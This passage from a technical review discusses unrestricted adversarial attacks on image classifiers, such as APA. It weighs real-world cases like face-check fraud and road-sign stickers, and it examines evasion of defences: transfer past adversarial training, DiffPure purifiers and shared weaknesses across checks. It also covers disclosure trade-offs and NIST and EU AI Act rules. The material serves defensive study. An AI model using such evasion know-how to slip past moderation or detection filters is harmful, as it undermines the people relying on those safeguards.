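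APA's laboratory results are only a rough guide to this setting. On ImageNet, an attack succeeds even if the classifier only mistakes one breed of setter for another. A moderation filter may have only two outputs, "allowed" and "banned", and the attack has to move a picture from "banned" to "allowed" while people can still see what made it objectionable. A high ASR on 1,000 categories doesn't show how often an attack would manage this.

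Natural-looking errors matter more for detectors of AI-generated images, because someone spreading a fake photograph wants it to convince people as well as pass the detector. The attacker also has more freedom than in APA, because the fake doesn't have to resemble an existing photograph. Eddoubi et al. and Zhou et al. have shown in the laboratory that these detectors are easy to fool, but the real-world examples that Vassilev et al. discuss include no attacks on them. Detectors also miss many unaltered images from generators that weren't in their training data, so a fake can pass without an attack on the detector.

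Fraud against face recognition has been documented. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, as people tried to claim unemployment benefits under false names. They wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of other people. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to verify fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The 80,000 figure counts attempts, not successes. Many of these disguises might also fool a person, in which case they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. Image generators were used for impersonation, which requires neither a surrogate classifier nor a reward for fooling one.

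Researchers have also printed eyeglass frames that make face recognition systems mistake the wearer for someone else. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an intruder would choose this method at a guarded entrance, where a high-quality prosthetic disguise could fool the guard as well as the system.

The evidence of risk to driving comes from experiments. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which altered inputs caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers to read stop signs as speed limits. In one experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs. An attack on a real car has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and has to fool an object detector that examines many regions of the scene at once. APA changes a digital file, but a car's camera takes its own picture of the road, so an attacker would have to print the altered sign, and the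 effect might not survive.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) objects to such evidence more generally, because researchers tend to attack a model on its own, while a real attacker faces the whole system. A car that brakes at an unrecognised junction could be safe even if its sign classifier is wrong. The surrounding system can also be the weaker part, as the fake driving licences suggest.

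### Who gains from a better attack?

A company testing its own classifier has the weights, so it can compute gradients directly and doesn't need a surrogate. To find where the classifier fails and retrain it, the company needs a wide variety of errors with labels it can trust. An outside attacker needs images that fool a model they have never seen. APA's main achievement, better transfer, therefore helps the attacker more than the company. Some versions of APA differ widely in transfer but fool their own surrogate almost equally well, so a company testing its own model would see little difference between them.

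Transfer has some value for defenders. A company can use it to learn what an outsider could achieve, and it helps independent researchers who have no access to the model. Pictures that fool many classifiers can also reveal errors caused by shared training data, which a company would want to fix even if nobody attacked it.

Advances in naturalness help attackers and testers more equally. Testers need images that still match their labels, because retraining on an image labelled "dog" that no longer looks like one teaches the classifier a wrong association. Reliable label checks may even help testers more, since an attacker who needs only one successful image can check it by eye.

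Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot prove a model safe but is still worthwhile, because it can close off many lines of attack and make attacks harder than most attackers are willing or able to manage. They also recommend that researchers who propose a defence try hard to break it themselves. Earlier work supports this advice. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one.

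### Publishing methods and code

Such tests are easier to repeat if the attacks are public. Wang and colleagues benchmarked attacks that transfer between classifiers, and they maintain an open library of more than 100 of them. Without public code, they could not easily have checked the comparisons in earlier papers, and defenders might have prepared for the wrong attacks.

Publishing an attack is also riskier here than in ordinary software security. A researcher who finds a software bug can usually tell the manufacturer, wait for a patch and then publish. No comparable patch exists for adversarial examples. A company can retrain its classifier, but the new version will have its own weaknesses, and attackers may find them by running the published attack with a different surrogate.

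Defenders can also benefit from a published attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of pictures, which the defender can sample for training. An attack made on a public surrogate fits this description fairly well, because a defender can run the published method on the same surrogate. The advantage shrinks if the attacker changes the surrogate or the settings, and it disappears if the attacker can adapt the pictures to the defender's own model.

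The risk also depends on what researchers release. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of the 100 evasive phishing pages. Criminals had already used those tricks, so defenders probably learned more from the release than attackers did. Releasing a program that optimises pictures against a named commercial filter would instead save an attacker most of the work and add little to scientific understanding. Papers such as *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* fall between these two cases. Withholding APA's code would slow unskilled attackers, but not those who can combine its published components.

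A tool made with good intentions can still be unsafe to release. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of programs that let artists protect their copyright by altering their pictures to damage any model trained on them. Anyone can use the same programs to corrupt training data on a large scale.

### Adversarial training without a norm limit

Of the protections available, adversarial training has the best record. Instead of minimising a classifier's average loss on ordinary pictures, the developer minimises its loss on the worst picture that an attack can find near each one:

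$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \tau} J\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $w$ is the classifier's weights and $\tau$ is the limit on each pixel. Training alternates between finding the worst $\delta$ and correcting the classifier's answer.

The table shows how well several norm-limited attacks performed in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The attacks made all the images using a ResNet-50 surrogate and changed no pixel value by more than 16/255. The last two columns cover defences.

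| Attack | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| The same with momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| PI-FGSM, which spreads changes over patches | 74.9% | 16.3% | 42.1% | 38.3% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% | 41.3% |

The success rate on VGG-16 is 48 percentage points higher for the strongest attack than for the weakest, but only 10 points higher on the adversarially trained model. That model fails about 40% of the time even under the weakest attack, probably mostly because of mistakes it would make without any attack. Vassilev and colleagues say that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and requires extra computation to generate attacks throughout training. They also warn that greater robustness can make a model less fair.

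To cover unrestricted attacks, a developer could replace the small pixel changes with pictures from a generator $G$:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}(x)} J\big(f_w(G(z)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{Z}(x)$ is the set of latents whose pictures still show what $x$ shows. This version has two difficulties. Nobody can write down $\mathcal{Z}(x)$, so some of the pictures will have the wrong label, and a classifier trained on them will learn to call a cat a dog. The other difficulty is time. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, and at ACA's speed of 125 seconds each, attacking all of them once would keep a graphics card busy for five years. Trained attackers such as those in PROBE and SPARED are much faster, but developers have used them mainly for detectors of synthetic images, where the labels are easier to get right.

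Ordinary adversarial training may still help against redrawn pictures, since a classifier trained this way was the only defence that clearly weakened APA. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. This answer can be proven to stay the same only within a certain L2 distance of the original picture, and a recoloured or redrawn dog can lie far outside that distance.

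### Purifying the picture

DiffPure leaves the classifier alone and cleans its input by adding noise and removing it again. If an attacker has added a change $\delta$ to the picture $x$, the noisy version is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

A pixel change of 8/255 is about 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models use. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$, the change shrinks to 0.056. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, eight times as large, so it hides the attack in any single pixel.

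But a denoising network processes many pixels together. Suppose the attack raises every pixel in a 100 by 100 patch by the same 0.063. The average noise over the patch has a standard deviation of 0.0045, so the change stands out at about twelve times the noise, and the network will tend to restore it along with the rest of the picture. Unrestricted attacks make this kind of change to colours, shapes and textures, and the changes look like parts of a real scene, so purifiers did little against IDATA and APA. Adding more noise would erase more of the attack, but also details such as the markings that separate one breed from another.

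DiffPure is not reliable against pixel attacks either. In the table, it stopped the basic attack almost entirely but let through 41.3% of the pictures made with GRA. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) optimised pictures against a classifier protected by one publicly known diffusion purifier, with changes of at most 4/255. When they replaced that purifier with others based on filtering, compression or diffusion, the pictures still succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

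The attacker in this experiment knew the classifier behind the purifier, so the figure doesn't predict success against a completely hidden system. But it shows that keeping the choice of purifier secret, or switching between purifiers at random, gives little protection. Purifiers designed to restore the same natural picture can share the same weaknesses.

### Several checks and human review

A defender also gains less from using several checks if they tend to miss the same attacks. If three checks each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. If an attack that gets past one check has an 80% chance of getting past the next, the share rises to 12.8%. Two checks would let 16% through, so the third adds little.

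Wang, Zheng and colleagues want developers to treat variety among defences as a goal in itself. They studied transfer only within each family of defences, so it is still unknown how well a purifier and an adversarially trained classifier would back each other up. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining pictures with text does not necessarily make a model harder to fool, and that researchers have built attacks on both kinds of input at once.

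A check that doesn't depend on the picture is less likely to fail when the image classifier does. A car can compare its camera images with a map of known stop signs, a platform can look at an account's history, and a benefits office can compare a claim with employment records. Optimising a picture doesn't help an attacker get past these checks, so the attacker has to find another way around each one.

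Human review is in principle particularly well suited to adversarial examples, because by definition a person still judges them correctly. A moderator who looks at an altered picture will see the banned content that the classifier missed, but the picture has to reach a moderator first. Like many systems, the phishing detector sent its uncertain cases to security analysts, but this doesn't catch errors made with high confidence. A platform can add random checks, though these mostly catch large-scale attacks. If a platform receives ten million pictures a day, including 100 hidden attacks, and people check 10,000 pictures at random, they will see an attack about once every ten days.

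User reports fill part of this gap for content that offends someone, but they are less useful for synthetic images because people often cannot tell a good fake from a photograph.

### Limits on tuning open models

Developers can also try to make generators harder to misuse. Model immunisation changes a model's weights before release so that fine-tuning it for a particular harmful purpose, such as imitating an artist without permission, works badly. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until it fails, while trying to keep the model useful for everything else. In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported that four immunisation methods became much less effective, and sometimes useless, when the attacker's data, training settings or starting weights differed from those the developer had simulated.

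Even reliable immunisation would probably not stop APA, because APA fine-tunes the generator only to reproduce one ordinary photograph, and immunisation is meant to preserve that kind of harmless adaptation. Immunisation is better suited to trained attackers, whose fine-tuning has a hostile goal, but Li and colleagues did not test it for that purpose.

### NIST AI 100-2 and Article 15

NIST's guide AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, reflects these limits. It classes adversarial inputs as "evasion attacks" and identifies three defences that have held up under strong testing: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's answer cannot change within a given range of inputs, but it is too slow for large networks. The guide is voluntary and sets no limit on how much risk an organisation should accept. It advises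 organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond adversarial testing.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording does not limit the size of a change, so it covers unrestricted adversarial examples as well as faint noise.

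The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 15, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

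The article will apply to only some of the uses discussed above. The list of high-risk systems includes remote face recognition but not systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, the kind of check that fraudsters attacked at ID.me. It also leaves out ordinary content moderation. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, which are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account.

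Companies also lack an agreed way to show that they comply. Under the Act, a system that follows harmonised European standards is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others, including any that would specify how to test a classifier against adversarial inputs, are still in preparation.
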